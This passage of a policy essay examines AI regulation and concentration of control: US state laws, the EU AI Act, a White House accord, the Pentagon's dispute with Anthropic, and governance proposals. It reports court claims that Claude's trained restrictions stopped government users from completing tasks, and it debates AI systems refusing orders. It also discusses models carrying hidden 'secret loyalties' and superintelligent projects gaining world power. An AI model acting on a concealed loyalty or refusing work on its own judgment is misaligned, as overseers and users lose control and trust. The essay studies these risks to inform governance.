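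One part of SB 53 does deal with concentration. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own. The legislature would still have to pay for the cluster to be built.

Making companies keep their promises can also lead them to promise less. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, which covers models the company uses internally and commits it to working with outside testers. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version. The new framework mostly covers models OpenAI releases, and it says only that the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI risks fines under SB 53 if it breaks this weaker framework.

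### New York, Europe and the question of auditors

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Like SB 53, it addresses the harm a model might do to the public but doesn't cover who has the right to command the model.

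The EU's AI Act goes further in principle. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. The act defines those risks to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which could easily cover a company that used its models to entrench its own power. But the code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Of these, harmful manipulation comes closest to covering a controller who steers public opinion.

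Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but the act's duties still bind both companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, a single maximum fine under SB 53 would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for a larger company.

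Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the people who would check AI developers. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, and certified companies would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Companies could then have chosen a lenient certifier. The arrangement also resembles the Stationers' bargain with the Crown. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A registered auditor with access to weights and training data could at least look for secret loyalties, though neither bill was mainly about concentration of control.

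### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including all five leading American developers, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks the monitoring works and fixes problems
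- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January too.

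Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do them. She complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a giant loophole, and asks who will audit the auditors. An independent committee is also a weak check at a company such as SpaceX, where Musk can replace most of the directors. SpaceX is a controlled company, so it is also exempt from the stock exchange's rule that most directors be independent. All four layers concern models that behave dangerously, so a model that obeys an ambitious owner could pass all of them.

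The accord followed a presidential order in June that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation. Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Evaluators inside the building

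In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could see what a published framework doesn't show, such as how a model behaves months before release and who uses it in the meantime.

The promise could do more to limit concentration of control than any of the laws, depending on its terms. The evaluators would need to see logs of how executives use the models, as well as test results, and have the right to tell a regulator what they found without the company's permission. Their employer would also have to be able to survive without the company's money. Evaluators who check only for weapons and hacking would improve safety but wouldn't make it harder for an executive to misuse a model. Whatever its terms, the promise is voluntary, so the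 company could end the arrangement when it wanted to.

### Competition law

A monopolist can evade rules that a company with rivals would have to follow, because the public can't easily do without its product. Competition law is meant to keep those rivals in business. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces it, but the investigation of leading AI companies that the agency confirmed in September 2026 is mostly about unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which says pressure increased after the attack on Hugging Face.

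The FTC had earlier examined market structure in a January 2025 study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In return for investing, the cloud companies received shares of revenue, some rights to be consulted, and promises that the developers would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The FTC warned that such deals could make it harder to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. It did not find that any of them broke the law. Britain's competition authority decided against full investigations of these partnerships.

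Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of shares, designed mainly for its strategic partners, that carries no general voting rights, according to NDTV Profit. This limits the partners' influence through share ownership, but those that also supply Anthropic's compute still have power over the company as suppliers.

Interoperability rules could help users switch AI assistants. A controller has less hold over people who can move their stored history to another assistant and run any assistant on the same phone. Europe has gone furthest here. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. In January 2026 the European Commission began working out how Google must give rival assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses. These cases resemble the fight over membership of the Associated Press.

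An agreement among competitors to slow AI development could break competition law. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay more capable models might look very similar. The developers could defend the promise as a safety standard, but they might not win. A government order that applied to all of them would avoid the problem, because they would not need to make an agreement with each other. Sharing test results or methods for finding hidden loyalties in AI models carries less legal risk, since it does not have to reduce what anyone sells.

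OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. This would end a dangerous race but combine two of the leading developers. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to say whether the promise still stands and how it would carry it out. Such a merger would need much stronger outside checks than either company has now.

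### Does regulation protect the incumbents?

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams more easily than small ones. A hypothetical rule that cost $10 million a year to follow would take 2% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 0.05% at one earning $20 billion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a protective "moat".

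There is some evidence for this from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology firms they used by about 15% soon after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The market for those firms' services also became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to the others. Websites apparently dropped small suppliers and kept the one they thought safest.

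The AI laws differ in that their main duties fall on very large developers. Because of SB 53's revenue threshold, a start-up spends little on compliance until it succeeds. The threshold doesn't remove the problem altogether, because a company just below it has a reason to stay there or to sell itself to a larger one, and a challenger that wants to train a frontier model will have to meet the same standards as Google.

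Rules also differ in how much they protect incumbents. If a company needs a licence to train a model, the licensing body, and anyone who can influence it, can keep competitors out. Requiring companies to publish a safety framework or let auditors examine the weights gives nobody that power, although complying still costs money. Duties that apply only to the leading companies, such as logging executives' use of unrestricted models, could even help smaller competitors. The case for regulation is therefore much stronger when the rules start with the companies that already have the most power than when they decide who may join them.

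## What can limit a government that controls powerful AI?

Only governments can force AI companies to obey rules, but they are also among the customers with the most to gain from misusing AI. A state that can take a company's best models offline with a single order, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026, can also stop a chief executive who tries to seize control. But if the state then runs the best AI itself, it may no longer need the soldiers, officials and taxpayers who used to be able to restrain it by refusing to cooperate.

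### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets by itself. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

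In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded a contract covering "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. WFMD reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

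On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later observed that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

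Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In March his department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

### What the courts decided

The department had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

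| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Was the ban retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
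| Effect | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the department remove Claude and bar its use in defence contracts |

Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for fearing sabotage. But in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its fears. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The two sides had also disagreed during an overseas operation about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant.

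Some of this evidence is weak. The refusals that the government's lawyers stressed in California involved the ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control had been using, and Anthropic resolved the problem. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

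In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic can work for other agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude in their other business.

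Courts are often most reluctant to restrain a government in wartime, which is also when the government has most reason to rush AI into use. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

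### Should a company be able to refuse?

The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. An officer can't safely plan an operation around software whose maker may object halfway through. If Anthropic can attach conditions to national defence, so can an owner with worse motives, such as protecting sales in a hostile country.

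Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, went further in November, saying Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the undisputed facts in the California case, where Anthropic had agreed to drop all but the two restrictions.

On the other side, allowing "all lawful uses" lets the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. The law also has gaps that AI makes more serious. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into a file on every citizen. An elected government also includes a legislature, and Anthropic was arguing only with the executive branch.

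Both sides accepted that the department could buy from another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also punish a supplier for refusing. Lin's answer seems better for limiting concentration of control, because few companies will refuse a government that can ruin them for it.

Even so, a company's refusal is a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised these concerns. Competition protects the public from a dominant company, but it also helps a government find a supplier that will accept its terms. A statute banning the two uses would apply to every supplier and have more democratic authority than a contract. Internal policy is easier to change than a statute. The Pentagon issued a directive in 2012 requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it can rewrite that directive without asking Congress.

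### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors propose that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law out of loyalty. The law could give AI agents duties without making them legal persons or granting them rights.

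An AI system's refusal to carry out a harmful order matters most in government, where punishing people afterwards often fails. Officials have immunity from many lawsuits, and an American president can pardon federal crimes. A refusal comes before the harm, as when a soldier will not fire on a crowd. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

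The main objection to an AI that refuses illegal orders is about who interprets the law. If the AI defers to the government's lawyers, it will refuse very little. In 2002 the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard prisoners, and it did not withdraw that reasoning until 2004. If the AI relies on its own judgement, the company that trained it gains power over an elected government. Waiting for a court would be safer but often too slow.

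An AI could refuse only orders that almost any judge would call illegal, such as closing parliament by force or defying a final court ruling. For disputed orders with lasting consequences, it could wait for an emergency court ruling. The legality of many orders would still be unclear, but seizing a country usually takes some acts that are clearly illegal. This approach would help less against a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament, and an AI that simply followed the law might have obeyed every order after that.

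In its ruling, the appeals court's majority treated training a model to decline tasks as a way of "manipulating" it. A supplier that trained its model to refuse illegal orders might therefore also face a ban if the department disagreed about what was illegal. Congress could remove that risk by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders.

### Several suppliers and several commanders

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, so that one secret loyalty or software flaw can't affect every weapon. As an illustration, suppose an army has three suppliers, and each one's system independently has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty. The chance that at least two systems are compromised would be about 0.7%, compared with a 5% chance that the whole army is compromised if it relies on one supplier.

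But with three suppliers, the chance of at least one being compromised would rise to about 14%. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, the other two suppliers' systems would have to be able to stop the compromised one. All three suppliers would also have to use different underlying models.

Having several suppliers does much less to restrain the government itself. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every departmental contract for AI services. If three suppliers accepted those terms, a president could use all three companies' AI systems and would face no more legal limits than before.

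The number of people who can command the weapons therefore also matters. Forethought suggests that lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted a large force would need their cooperation. Alternatively, it suggests that the weapons could act as one force, but only after several people had approved the order. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

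The first arrangement fails if the president can dismiss each officer who refuses and appoint someone obedient, so some of those giving approval would need protection from dismissal. The second would be too slow for shooting down a missile, so local defence could stay automatic, with joint approval required only for large or offensive operations. Forethought also raises the more speculative idea of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

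### AI for the legislature, courts and opposition

Forethought wants AI that is good at political strategy to be widely available. If that is too dangerous, it wants at least all political parties and foreign governments to have access. Military AI would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. An opposition party could then use AI as good as the president's to search a thousand-page emergency bill for a clause that cancels elections. A court could use it to check whether an agency had obeyed an earlier ruling.

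Equal access would have to include compute, because a legislature that could run only a few copies of a model would probably discover most abuses too late.

The legislature would also need records to examine. Forethought recommends that representatives of all major parties see who is using government AI, for what purposes and with how much compute. But a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks them for information. This gives the White House more opportunity to influence what the contractors tell Congress.

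### Dividing power inside a central project

A country might put its frontier AI development into one project, whether or not that is wise. In that case, Forethought proposes that the government work with private companies instead of nationalising them. Under its proposal, legislative committees and courts would oversee the project, ideally along with allied countries, and the project's rules would forbid using the AI to benefit one person or party.

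Inside the project, different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Several people would review all the code. When training ended, staff would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Anyone holding a copy could later check for tampering. But a fingerprint can't reveal a secret loyalty that somebody inserted during training, so auditors would also need the training data and code.

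Forethought suggests that countries could share decisions through an agreement like the one Britain and the United States made in Quebec in 1943. Each promised not to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. In 1946 Congress, largely unaware of the secret agreement, cut off most nuclear cooperation, and two years later Britain gave up its veto. A veto over AI would last longer if the partner held something the AI project needed, such as part of the chip supply.

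A would-be ruler could still remove many of these protections. Forethought argues that a leader is less likely to consider a coup if the opportunity never arises, and that even powerful people benefit from rules that protect them from one another. A governing party that expects to lose an election some day therefore has a reason to accept such rules. That reason is strongest while nobody knows who will be in office when AI becomes powerful enough to make a coup possible, which is a reason to adopt the rules early.

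### What governments had done by December 2026

On 4 October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier he had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the force deals with AI in general. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also look at how agencies could use their existing authority to respond better to AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

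According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the force coordinates and advises, and the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, among others, but it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other named leaders, also administration officials, are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, so the force includes people whose use of AI most needs outside scrutiny. It may improve the government's oversight of companies, but nothing in its announced design limits the president.

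The United States has also begun talks with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the two sides planned another exchange by November. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks like these could prevent an accident from starting a war and might ease the pressure to deploy untested weapons, but they give neither government a say in how the other uses AI on its own citizens.

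### Would an international body spread control?

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought consider a case in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work) gains an overwhelming lead. The project's governing board would have the final say over the AI systems' goals. If those systems soon became superintelligent, the board could become a world government without anyone having planned it. The project might choose to give the power back, but no one else could force it to.

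MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively conclude that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments, because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would give authoritarian countries little formal power, but large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. Otherwise those countries might steal the weights or attack the project. Both authors stress that other considerations could outweigh these arguments.

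Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly in line with its population at the start. One vote per person would let a country gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, while one vote per country would give each person in about 100 small states at least 100 times the voting power of an American. However, fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

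The arrangement would also be temporary, with a date for renegotiation. MacAskill and Hadshar cite Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began under interim rules in 1964. The American member initially held 61% of the votes, and permanent rules that reduced American control took effect in 1973. The precedent is encouraging, but communications satellites did not give the United States the means to overpower its partners if it disliked the new terms. A member that hosted most of an AI project's data centres might have those means. Votes would protect the others only if they also held some of the compute or could shut the project down.

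An international body that inspects data centres would add a check on national governments without holding powerful AI itself. If the body instead owned the only frontier system, it would replace several possible controllers with one. This might still be safer than a single country's project, because more governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the system. But if they did agree, there would be no frontier system outside their control, whereas Galileo could be printed by Dutch presses outside the Catholic Church's control.
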